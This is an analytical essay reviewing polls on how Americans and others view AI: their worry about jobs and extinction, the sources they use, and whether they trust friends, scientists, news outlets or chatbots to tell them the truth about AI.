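Roser compared five random-sample surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. Their questions differed, but in all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, although Pew introduced the question differently then, with a short definition of AI.

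Quinnipiac's polls show more clearly when opinion changed. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so some of the rise may have come from people making up their minds. In September 2026, the share expecting more harm than good was 53%, about the same as in March. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose faster, from 56% to 70% in the year to March. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise on a similar question, from 73% in 2025 to 79%.

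Some measures of opinion on AI have hardly changed. When YouGov asked Americans to pick words for how they felt about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" both in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and in *AI* (2026), about a year later. Annenberg interviewed largely the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance, but the share who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%.

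Unlike general unease, fear of extinction seems to have faded while chatbots were becoming familiar. In April 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became popular, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, the share was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a survey in late 2024.

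Concern about AI ending humanity has risen sharply among liberals since 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. A similar gap appears between the parties in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Liberals and conservatives live with the same AI systems, so better technology alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. The two groups may have heard different warnings or believed different people.

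### Common but shallow, or real but seldom prompted?

The evidence for calling the fear shallow comes mainly from Jain's poll, in which 27% of voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI that high. Only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the voters who ranked it there had some other reason.

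In a YouGov poll about possible causes of extinction, 18% of Americans said that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade. So some people who tell pollsters that AI will probably cause extinction may be expressing general gloom rather than a view about AI. The same may be true of the strangers who calmly accepted the cycling campaigner's warnings.

The other reading is that people sincerely fear a catastrophe but seldom think about it unless asked. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found in 2023 that only 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when they thought about AI, while 50% thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society. A fear can be sincere even if it rarely comes to mind first, just as most people seldom think about a house fire but would consider one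 serious.

Ranking AI outside the top two issues is also weak evidence that voters are indifferent to it, because they have to choose between AI and problems that already affect them, such as rent or hospital bills. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by the firm Blue Rose Research in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Hardly anyone would say that Americans hold shallow views on abortion, even though it ranked below AI. However, the voters in this poll were worried about the economy and inequality, so their answers are evidence that AI matters to them as an issue, not that they deeply fear extinction.

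Jain also compares opinion on AI to opinion on abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. Jain expects opinion on AI to shift the same way if a danger that now seems theoretical becomes real. The comparison is plausible for job losses, which people would notice as they happened. It is less useful for extinction, which would leave voters no time to react, though a smaller disaster might serve as a warning.

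In several surveys, people who knew more about AI, or said they did, were more worried about it, which suggests that the fear doesn't come mostly from ignorance. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do, and 79% of high scorers called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. In the survey that MarketingProfs reported, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

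In the Public Record, however, people who used AI every day at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm on the list. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of people who adopt technology early. Knowledge of AI could also reflect traits such as education or an interest in the news, and low scorers in Bryson Gillette's survey may have read the questions less carefully. Still, the link between knowledge and worry makes it hard to dismiss the fear as a misunderstanding that more information would clear up.

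People's policy preferences are consistent with a sincere but limited fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Far more people wanted some restraint than thought extinction likely in Jain's poll. But respondents give up nothing by asking for restraint, and many would want it because of concerns about jobs, privacy or misinformation.

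"Shallow" can mean that a fear has little influence on how people vote or that they would readily give it up. Jain's figures support the first meaning, since very few people treat extinction by AI as a political priority. There is much less evidence for the second. Annenberg found that people's answers about AI's effect on the country were fairly stable between the two waves, with a correlation of 0.64 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but it did not ask about extinction. Asking the same voters Jain's question twice, a few months apart, would show whether the 27% are largely the same people each time.

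## Where do people hear about AI, and which channels do they believe?

Americans hear about AI mainly from social media and the news. They trust local news more than national news, and they trust most social media platforms less than either. Their trust in chatbots' answers varies widely with how often they use chatbots. Nearly all of this evidence is about trust in a channel in general, because pollsters seldom ask whether people believe what they hear there about AI.

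### Social media first, with the news close behind

When Bryson Gillette asked American adults where they get information about AI, the top answers were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. Science communicators and traditional news were the top sources for the quarter of adults who knew most about what AI can already do. For everyone else, the top sources were social media and traditional news. Perhaps science communicators teach people more than social media does, or perhaps people who are already curious about AI seek out science communicators.

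Where people got their information also varied with their opinions. About one in six adults were content for companies to keep developing advanced AI as they do now, and this group was more likely than others to get information from AI companies. People who wanted to ban AI as capable as human experts, or delay it until it is shown to be safe, were more likely not to look for information about AI at all. They probably come across any warnings by accident, while watching or scrolling through something else.

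Almost any messenger can reach people through social media. Someone who watches a clip from the evening news on Facebook could truthfully name either social media or traditional news as the source. A scientist's YouTube video could count as social media or as science communication. The ranking is therefore much better evidence of which channels people notice than of whom they hear from.

Results from surveys about news in general depend a lot on whether the question is about the sources people prefer or the ones they use. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025), 37% of Americans preferred to get their news from television, 27% from social media and 16% from news websites or apps. More than half of 18- to 24-year-olds preferred social media, while about 60% of people aged 65 and over preferred television. But when asked which digital platforms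 they had used for news in the past week, 52% of respondents named YouTube and 51% Facebook, ahead of news websites at 44%. Many people evidently get news from sources other than their favourite.

The same shift is happening in other countries. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) describes the latest annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. For the first time, more people got online news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' websites and apps. Only 37% said they trusted the news, the lowest share since 2015.

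### Local news, national news and the feed

Two American polls let us compare the channels. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports that the communications agency Proof Strategies polled 1,501 adults in November 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) covers a poll of 5,193 adults.

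| Channel | Trust it to provide reliable information (November 2025) | Have a lot of or some trust in its information (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local news | 51% for television, 47% for newspapers | 75% |
| National news | 39% for newspapers, 39% for cable news | 62% |
| Social media | 41% for YouTube, 31% for Facebook, 29% for Instagram, 29% for X, 20% for Twitch | 38% |
| AI searches | 37% | Not asked |

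Pew's figures for news are much higher, probably in part because they include people with only "some" trust. Both polls put local news ahead of national news. Both also suggest that most people don't trust the leading source of information about AI, although YouTube scored about as well as national newspapers.

Far fewer people report trusting the news when the question is stricter. In September 2025, only 28% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the press and broadcasters to cover events "fully, accurately and fairly", according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* Pew's figure for national news organisations that month was 56%. Someone who thinks a national paper gets most of its facts right but leaves out things that don't suit it would count as trusting in Pew's poll, but might well not in Gallup's.

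Trust differs most by age for social media. In Pew Research Center's poll, 52% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from social media sites, compared with 25% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults also use social media for news more than older adults do. Among Republicans aged 30 to 49, almost as many trusted social media (44%) as national news (46%).

The gap between the parties is widest for national news, which 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans trust at least somewhat. For local news the figures are 81% and 69%, and for social media 40% and 37%. Trust in national news can't by itself explain why fear of extinction by AI has grown among liberals but not conservatives, because the gap was wider in 2022, at 77% to 42%, before liberals' fear grew. It could still have contributed if national outlets began to run more warnings, since Democrats would give those more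 weight.

Local television's lead is hard to apply to AI because viewers can check a station's traffic and weather reports against their own experience, but not its report on whether AI might escape human control. They may trust that report because they trust the rest of the bulletin, or they may notice that the presenter knows no more about AI than they do. Bryson Gillette's results slightly favour the second possibility. Of the four sources it lists as most trusted for guidance on AI safety, three are researchers or international bodies, and the only journalists are independent ones who specialise in technology.

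### Newsrooms that use AI themselves

People can trust a newspaper as a source and still doubt that it will use AI well. In Laughlin's poll for Morning Consult, net trust to use AI responsibly was minus 22 for news organisations, minus 23 for social media platforms and minus 14 for AI companies. These figures probably don't measure whether people believe the news, since national news organisations led social media by 24 points in Pew's poll.

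People's doubts seem to be about how carefully newsrooms use AI. *Public use of generative AI grows* (NewscastStudio, 2025) summarises a Reuters Institute survey in six countries, which found that only a third of people thought journalists regularly check AI-generated material before publishing it. In the same survey, 43% expected news outlets to differ greatly in how responsibly they use AI. People who expect such differences may still believe reporting on AI from an outlet they consider careful, so newsrooms' own use of AI need not damage trust in all of them equally.

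Few people have much evidence to use when they judge this. Only 19% said they saw AI labels on news stories every day, and 60% did not regularly see AI features on news sites. Most people must be relying on a general impression of journalists, AI or both.

### Suspicion of the algorithm

AI also helps choose what people see on social media, including what they see about AI. Taberez Ahmed Neyazi, Sheryl Wei Ting Ng and Audrey Yue ran five focus groups with 36 people in Singapore to learn how people make sense of AI in their daily lives and what worries them when they use it (*Understanding user interactions and perceptions of AI risk in Singapore*, 2023).

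According to *Understanding user interactions and perceptions of AI risk in Singapore* (2023), a summary from the researchers' university, NUS, participants questioned what appeared in their news feeds. They knew that technology companies adjust their algorithms to personalise content and draw people into "rabbit holes", where each item leads to more of the same. Some tried to outsmart the algorithm. Participants also wondered whether companies had programmed AI to manipulate them in subtle ways.

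Neyazi and colleagues doubted that this awareness offers much protection, because users tried to outwit the system only sporadically and many might still be influenced by it. That seems right, since the bus driver can know that a feed favours alarming videos and still not know whether a particular one is true. The driver could discount every warning about AI as clickbait, including the accurate ones, or could watch ten alarming videos in a row and come to feel that everybody is worried.

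The participants questioned how feeds select content, which is different from questioning the content's claims about AI. The study covered only 36 people in one highly connected country, so it can't show how common their suspicion is, but it helps explain how people can spend hours on a channel they say they distrust.

### Learning from one's own use

People who use AI learn about it firsthand, without having to trust a journalist or company. The public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). The report compared users who said generative AI had significantly improved their understanding of complex ideas with users who said it had made no real difference.

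In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, people whom AI had helped were more likely to trust it than people who had noticed no difference. Depending on the country, 58% to 86% of the first group trusted AI, compared with 21% to 50% of the second, a gap of 36 to 45 percentage points. Edelman calls this "the power of personal experience" and concludes that good experiences at work can transform how much people trust the technology.

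Edelman asked about trust in AI and its benefits in the same survey, so the comparison doesn't show which came first. People who already trust AI probably use it more often, bring it harder questions and take its answers more seriously, which would give it more chances to help. In the same survey, 63% of frequent users said AI had improved their understanding of complex ideas, compared with 28% of rare users. Someone who likes AI may also credit it with an insight that a sceptic would attribute to their own effort. A third factor, such as youth or a desk job, could make people both more trusting and more likely to find AI useful.

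In November 2025, the research organisation NORC asked a random sample of 1,090 American adults how much they trusted information from AI (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. The distrust among people who never used AI can't come from bad personal experience with anything they recognised as AI, so it must come from somewhere else, and it may be why they don't use it. Trust also rose with education and income, which is consistent with a third factor influencing both trust and use.

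Distrust of AI has grown in the United States even as more people use it. Laughlin reports that the share of adults who used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while the share who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Good experiences may have reassured some users while bad news put off other people, and Laughlin points to headlines about layoffs, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health. But any reassuring effect of personal use was too weak to offset other influences.

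Bad experiences don't explain much of the hostility either. Among AI users who told Edelman they reject the growing use of AI, only 18% said they had personally had a very bad experience with generative AI, and 70% said they had not.

To find out whether help from AI creates trust, researchers would have to give it to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who didn't receive it. They would also need to ask about danger, not just usefulness. In NORC's survey, 66% of daily users expected AI to make American society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of people who never used it, but 31% of daily users expected it to make society worse.

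### Asking the chatbot

People can also ask chatbots about AI, though few use them for news so far. Between 2025 and 2026, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across the countries in the Reuters Institute's annual survey, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Press Gazette reports that it stayed at 6% in the United States. Use of AI for information of any kind is growing faster. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, found that 11% of Americans used chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024, and 15% used AI-powered search results daily, up from 7%.

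Many people see AI summaries in search results without asking for them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of adults said they at least sometimes came across these summaries. Of those who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot.

Mild trust helps explain why surveys give very different figures. Half of the adults in NORC's survey trusted information from AI, but only 5% trusted it a lot. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. A YouGov survey of 19 markets, described in Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (2026), ranked the United States last for trust in AI search. Americans seem willing to use AI answers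 without relying on them completely, which is sensible given that only 20% told AP-NORC that they are easy to verify.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, asked people how much they trust chatbots and elected officials. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* states that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but participants rated the two separately and weren't asked to choose between them.

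Those two figures show only that at least 30% trusted a chatbot but not their officials. The 58% who trusted their chatbot could include people who trusted their officials more. When asked more directly whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, 38% agreed. The 58% also comes from a single round of about 1,050 people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that 50% trusted their chatbot over three rounds.

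The participants were not typical adults either. The project recruits them through Prolific, a website where people sign up for online studies. According to Prolific, the project took people first-come, first-served in regions where recruits were scarce. Like other opt-in panels, this one probably leans towards people comfortable with technology. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, which compares responses to the same survey from Americans recruited by Prolific and by the polling firm Ipsos, gives another reason for caution.

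A worldwide average is also a poor guide to trust in Britain or the United States. In Laughlin's tracking data, net trust in ChatGPT was 72.5 in India, 18 in the United States and 11.2 in Britain. Press Gazette reports that 6% of Britons trust answers from AI chatbots, compared with about a fifth of people across all the countries surveyed.

The Collective Intelligence Project also found that 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Part of the gap may come from the wording. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that participants judged chatbots on whether they act in the participants' best interests, but companies on whether they "do what is right". Still, many people seem to judge chatbots separately from their makers. If the bus driver asks a chatbot whether AI could wipe out humanity, the driver may take the answer as a neutral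 second opinion on the company head's warning, even if that company built the chatbot.

None of these surveys asked whether people believe what chatbots tell them about AI's dangers. The nearest evidence is that 44.5% of the project's participants said they felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, while 4.8% felt less certain. Some of those who felt more certain may have checked a fact and found they were right. But a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could also strengthen their existing views about AI risk, whether they are worried or unconcerned.

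## Whom do people trust to tell them the truth about AI?

In polls, Americans trust friends and relatives most to tell the truth about AI, with scientists some way behind. But experts rank first when pollsters ask who should decide how companies develop AI, or whose guidance on safety people trust. These results are compatible because people can think a friend is honest without thinking the friend knows much about AI.

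### Friends and family ahead of scientists

The fullest comparison of messengers comes from the five-country poll Edelman (2025) ran in October 2025. Respondents rated up to 13 kinds of messenger on a nine-point scale by how much they trusted each one "to tell you the truth about generative AI". The table gives the percentage who chose one of the top four points, which Edelman counted as trust.

| Messenger | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
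| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| My friends and family | 71% | 71% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| Someone like me | 68% | 68% | 62% | 78% | 87% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53% | 60% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| My chief executive (employees only) | 50% | 52% | 46% | 67% | 83% |
| My head of technology (employees only) | 50% | 51% | 44% | 68% | 82% |
| My coworkers | 47% | 51% | 48% | 59% | 85% |
| Scientists at companies that help develop AI | 43% | 47% | 47% | 65% | 87% |
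| Technology journalists | 40% | 40% | 41% | 55% | 84% |
| Heads of non-profit organisations | 38% | 40% | 36% | 52% | 80% |
| Chief executives in general | 27% | 32% | 33% | 54% | 83% |
| Technology influencers | 27% | 25% | 22% | 40% | 84% |
| Government regulators | 25% | 36% | 33% | 44% | Not asked |
| Government leaders | 24% | 28% | 29% | 38% | Not asked |

More respondents trusted friends and family than scientists, by 18 points in the United States, 11 in Britain and 5 in Germany. Respondents rated each messenger separately, so they could trust more than one. The American shares for the two groups add up to 124%, so at least 24% of Americans must have trusted both. At least 18% trusted friends and family but not scientists.

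Edelman calls peers "The Only Consistently Trusted Voices on Gen AI". Elsewhere in the same report, it counts scores of 60% or more as trust and scores of 50% to 59% as neutral. By that standard, friends and family are only just trusted in Germany, and scientists are trusted in Britain, Brazil and China. Edelman can single out peers only because scientists fall a few points short in Germany and the United States.

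Edelman also sells communications advice, and the same heading begins with the advice to "Speak Through Peers". In Fortune, Richard Edelman (2025), who runs the firm, wrote that people were uneasy about AI's effect on jobs and didn't understand its benefits for the average consumer. A firm that treats distrust as an obstacle to selling AI has a reason to look for messengers who can overcome it. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Edelman did publish poor scores for chief executives, even though such people hire the firm. But it may explain why the firm asked about generative AI in general and not about AI's dangers. Someone could trust a sister's word on whether ChatGPT writes good letters but not ask her whether a future system might escape human control.

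*Crisis of Trust 2026* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Edelman's theme in 2005, long before chatbots, was "Trust Shifts from Authorities to Peers". People may therefore trust friends more about AI mostly because of how they feel about authority in general. But people can come to trust peers more without giving up on experts. Even in 2005, doctors and academics scored 60% in a poll of Americans about credible spokespeople for companies, while entertainers and athletes scored 4%.

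### Why Brazil and China look different

The Chinese scores range from 80% to 88%, compared with 24% to 71% for the American ones. Chinese respondents trusted technology influencers (84%) about as much as their coworkers (85%). The margin of error is about three points, so most of the Chinese ranking could be due to chance.

These high scores aren't specific to AI. In Edelman's (2026) general index, which averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations, China scored 80, Brazil 56, the United States 47, and Britain and Germany 44 each. Chinese respondents may really trust almost everyone on the list. They may also tend to pick high numbers, or prefer not to criticise powerful people in a survey. We can't tell from the poll which explanations are right, so its Chinese figures are weak evidence of which messengers people there would believe over others.

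Brazilians also gave high scores, but their scores varied by messenger, from 38% for government leaders to 78% for "someone like me". Scientists (72%) scored about the same as friends and family (69%), and chief executives scored twice as high as in the United States. Brazilians also trust AI itself more than Americans do. Edelman found that 67% of Brazilians trust it, compared with 32% of Americans, and in Laughlin's tracking data ChatGPT's net trust was 55.5 in Brazil and 18 in the United States. People who welcome a technology have less reason to suspect those who promote it, though trust in the promoters could equally have come first.

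The Brazilian sample may exaggerate the difference. Only 84% of Brazilians use the internet, compared with 93% of Americans, and Edelman warns that its online samples lean young, urban and affluent in countries where fewer people are online. Still, the Brazilian results are some evidence against the idea that people everywhere believe their friends over scientists.

### Honest, but well informed?

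Edelman's question combines honesty and knowledge, the two parts of credibility. Some respondents probably rated their friends' honesty, and others may have considered what their friends know.

Judging roughly from Edelman's longer list, respondents don't seem to have ranked messengers mainly by what they know. A company's head of technology usually knows more about AI than its chief executive, but American employees gave both the same score, 50%, and the two scores were within two points of each other in all five countries. Americans also trusted their own chief executive more than scientists at companies that help develop AI (43%), who are likely to understand it far better. Expertise did matter somewhat, since independent scientists scored well above journalists.

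Familiarity seems to have mattered more. Only 27% of Americans trusted chief executives in general, about half the share of employees who trusted their own chief executive. When Edelman asked Americans to choose between two outcomes, 70% thought it more likely that business leaders would not be honest with employees about jobs lost to generative AI.

People trust friends and family more than they trust other peers. In the United States, 47% trusted coworkers to tell the truth about AI, 24 points fewer than trusted friends and family. People without jobs may account for part of the gap, because Edelman apparently asked everyone about coworkers but asked only employees about bosses. Technology influencers, many of whom present themselves as their audience's peers, were trusted no more than chief executives. Friends may be credible largely because they have nothing to sell, so a company that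 followed Edelman's advice and recruited them as spokespeople could easily destroy that credibility.

The 68% of Americans who trust "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI gave the answer that is hardest to interpret. Respondents could have pictured a person with their job, their town or their opinions, and calling that person dishonest is close to calling themselves dishonest. Siegrist and colleagues' work on shared values suggests that people trust those who care about the same things. DiResta notes that people now express scepticism of anyone who "believes different facts and trusts different sources". If respondents pictured someone like-minded, they trust a person who would probably tell them what they already think about AI.

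Pollsters can also ask whether people trust their peers to use AI responsibly, which takes skill as well as honesty. In Laughlin's poll for Morning Consult, net trust to do so was plus 7 for family members, plus 5 for friends, and only plus 16 for respondents themselves. Even if every respondent had an opinion, a score of plus 7 would mean that no more than 54% trusted their family, compared with the 71% of Americans in Edelman's poll who trusted friends and family to tell the truth. The two polls asked different people, seven months apart, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many Americans would believe a relative about AI and still not trust that relative to use it well.

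Peers also have a smaller lead on this question. Schools and universities scored minus 3, only eight points below friends. If equally many people were undecided about each, the share of the public that trusted friends was about 4 percentage points higher than the share that trusted schools and universities. Trusting an institution to use AI isn't the same as trusting a scientist to explain it, so this result can't replace Edelman's comparison. But it suggests that friends have much less of an advantage once people have to consider competence.

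The bus driver may therefore believe the neighbour's shrug about extinction is sincere without assuming that the neighbour has looked into the risk. The shrug would still influence the driver by showing how a sensible person reacts to the warning. The driver could easily mistake this evidence of what people nearby think for evidence about AI.

### When experts come first

Anthropic asked Americans in the Public Record whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts led with 43%, followed by the federal government and international bodies with 20% each, state and local government with 19%, and AI companies with 15%. Bryson Gillette found that people most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety.

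Experts came first in both polls, but neither poll compared them with friends, so the results don't necessarily contradict Edelman's, in which peers came first on a question about telling the truth. Anthropic asked about institutions, and few people would want a friend or relative to set national policy anyway. The answers that Bryson Gillette reports also include no friends or relatives.

The polls agree much more closely about the messengers they have in common. Americans trust independent scientists more than companies or government, whether the question is about honesty, guidance or decisions. But support for independent experts isn't overwhelming in any of these polls. In Edelman's American sample, 53% said they trusted scientists to tell the truth, and in the Public Record 43% said they trusted independent experts to decide.

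Surveys need to ask separately whom people trust to tell the truth about AI and whom they trust to make decisions about it, because the answers can differ. Only 25% of Americans trusted government regulators to tell the truth about generative AI. But when Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, national regulatory agencies came second, behind international scientific organisations. People may want regulators to have power over AI companies without believing everything the regulators say. Because the question asked who *should* decide, respondents could also choose an agency that they would trust only if it did its job properly.

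International organisations did much better with Bryson Gillette's respondents than with Anthropic's, possibly because of the wording. Bryson Gillette asked about "international scientific organisations", which sounds like a panel of researchers, while Anthropic asked about "international bodies" in a question about decisions, which may have made people think of diplomats. Bryson Gillette's respondents had also read descriptions of very powerful AI before answering, which could have made an international approach seem more necessary.

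Friends and experts may also influence the same decision in different ways, as colleagues and a journal article did for the doctors in the antibiotic study that Katz worked on. Answers to Edelman's question can't show this, because someone who believes scientists on a friend's recommendation would report trusting both.

### People who trust nobody

About one in five adults told Bryson Gillette that they trust nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%), those who said they had no knowledge of it (31%), Republican women (31%), rural adults (29%) and conservatives (29%). The figures for smaller groups are less precise. The groups also overlap, so the survey can't show, for example, whether living in a rural area matters in itself or whether rural adults are just more conservative and less likely to use AI.

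Lack of contact with AI doesn't fully explain the distrust. Among the people who scored highest on knowledge of what AI can already do, 26% trusted nobody. People who scored lowest were more accepting of some messengers, and trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and non-profits. Someone who has never used a chatbot may tell a pollster they trust nobody because they have no idea whom to ask, while someone who follows the subject closely may say the same because they have heard enough conflicting claims to conclude that everybody has an agenda.

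Many of these people are worried about AI. Of those who were very concerned about its long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody. Their distrust may cause the worry, since people who believe nobody will be honest about the dangers have good reason to assume the worst. Or they may have become worried first and then lost patience with everyone who failed to act.

People who answered "nobody" probably meant nobody on the list. If 71% of Americans trust their friends and family to tell the truth about AI, many of those who rejected every researcher, journalist and company would still listen to a friend or relative. But people who have never used AI probably know others who haven't either, so the few people they trust may have no more experience with it than they do.

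### Able scientists whom people don't quite trust

The word "scientists" covers both professors who study AI and engineers who build it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Each round surveyed about 1,500 to 1,700 people from a random-sample panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated 13 statements about credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to the country and to themselves.

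AI scientists came out worst overall. The table gives average scores for six of the statements, with higher scores always more favourable.

| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
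| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

People mostly accept that AI scientists are competent but are much less sure that they are trustworthy. The gap between their competence and trustworthiness scores is 0.68, compared with 0.35 for scientists in general and 0.21 for climate scientists. By contrast, people think of a friend as honest but not necessarily well informed.

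Walter and colleagues attribute the poor ratings chiefly to one part of prudence, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. That statement got the lowest score of the 13, but the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59) than for unintended consequences (0.52). The two groups scored about the same on cutting corners, so people seem to worry less about AI scientists doing sloppy work than about where the work will lead.

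The wording of the question probably lowered AI scientists' ratings. Respondents to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) rated "scientists working on artificial intelligence", and many would picture people who build AI, who could fairly be blamed for its consequences. Climate scientists mostly study a danger that other people create. A university researcher who warns about AI is in a similar position and might get ratings closer to theirs. In Edelman's poll, 53% of Americans trusted scientists who study AI to tell the truth about it, ten points more than the share who trusted scientists at companies that help develop it.

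That preference for university scientists predates ChatGPT. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) asked 2,700 adults in early 2020 whom they trusted to keep society's best interests in mind as AI developed. University scientists came first, but only 23% of people mostly trusted them or trusted them very much. The figures were 18% for industry scientists, 10% for Facebook and 9% for Congress.

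More familiarity with AI hasn't yet improved the reputation of the people who make it. Walter and colleagues found no significant change in the overall ratings of AI scientists between February 2024 and February 2025, although many more Americans were using AI by then. They conclude that the negative views are more than a passing panic about a new technology. One year is a short test, but the finding counts against the idea that people only need to get used to AI.

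Many people doubt that scientists in general want a conversation with the public. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 7,066 American adults, conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in September and October 2025. While 79% thought scientists want to increase trust in the scientific community, only 31% thought scientists enjoy interacting with the public. And 41% agreed that scientists value hearing public views that might change their minds about the ethics of their research. A friend who listens to someone's worries about AI has an advantage over an expert who seems to want only to correct them.

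### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats differ much more about scientists than about how risky AI is. In Mackey and colleagues' survey, 68% of Democrats agreed that scientists act in the best interests of the public, compared with 43% of independents and 35% of Republicans. For a related Wisconsin report, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI will be for society, and 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two levels of risk. A scientist who warned about AI in October 2025 would therefore have found Republicans about as worried as Democrats, but only about half as likely to think that scientists act in the public's interest.

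The size of the party gap in trust in scientists depends on the question. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Pew figures showing that 76% of Americans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, with Republicans 22 points less likely than Democrats to say so. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of adults agreed that scientists act in the public's interest, and the gap was 33 points. It is easier to express "a fair amount of confidence" than to agree with a flat statement, and the harder question seems to divide the parties more.

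Liberals and conservatives are much less divided over AI scientists. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, and climate scientists 1.32 points higher in 2023. The difference for AI scientists was 0.28 points. Ideology explained 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists.

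This agreement isn't necessarily good news for AI scientists. The gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.28 because liberals marked AI scientists down, relative to other scientists, by 0.57 points more than conservatives did. Much of the agreement therefore comes from liberals withholding the extra trust they normally give scientists. They might still give it to university researchers. In Calice and colleagues' 2020 survey, 79% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans at least somewhat trusted university scientists to protect society's interests as AI developed.

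Dror Walter, the study's lead author, concluded in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not yet become a partisan issue in the United States. Some later results support this. In the center's survey of June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. The parties were further apart on policy, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the September 2026 YouGov poll, far more Democrats than Republicans called AI's risks very serious, which suggests that the parties may also be moving apart in how dangerous they think AI is.

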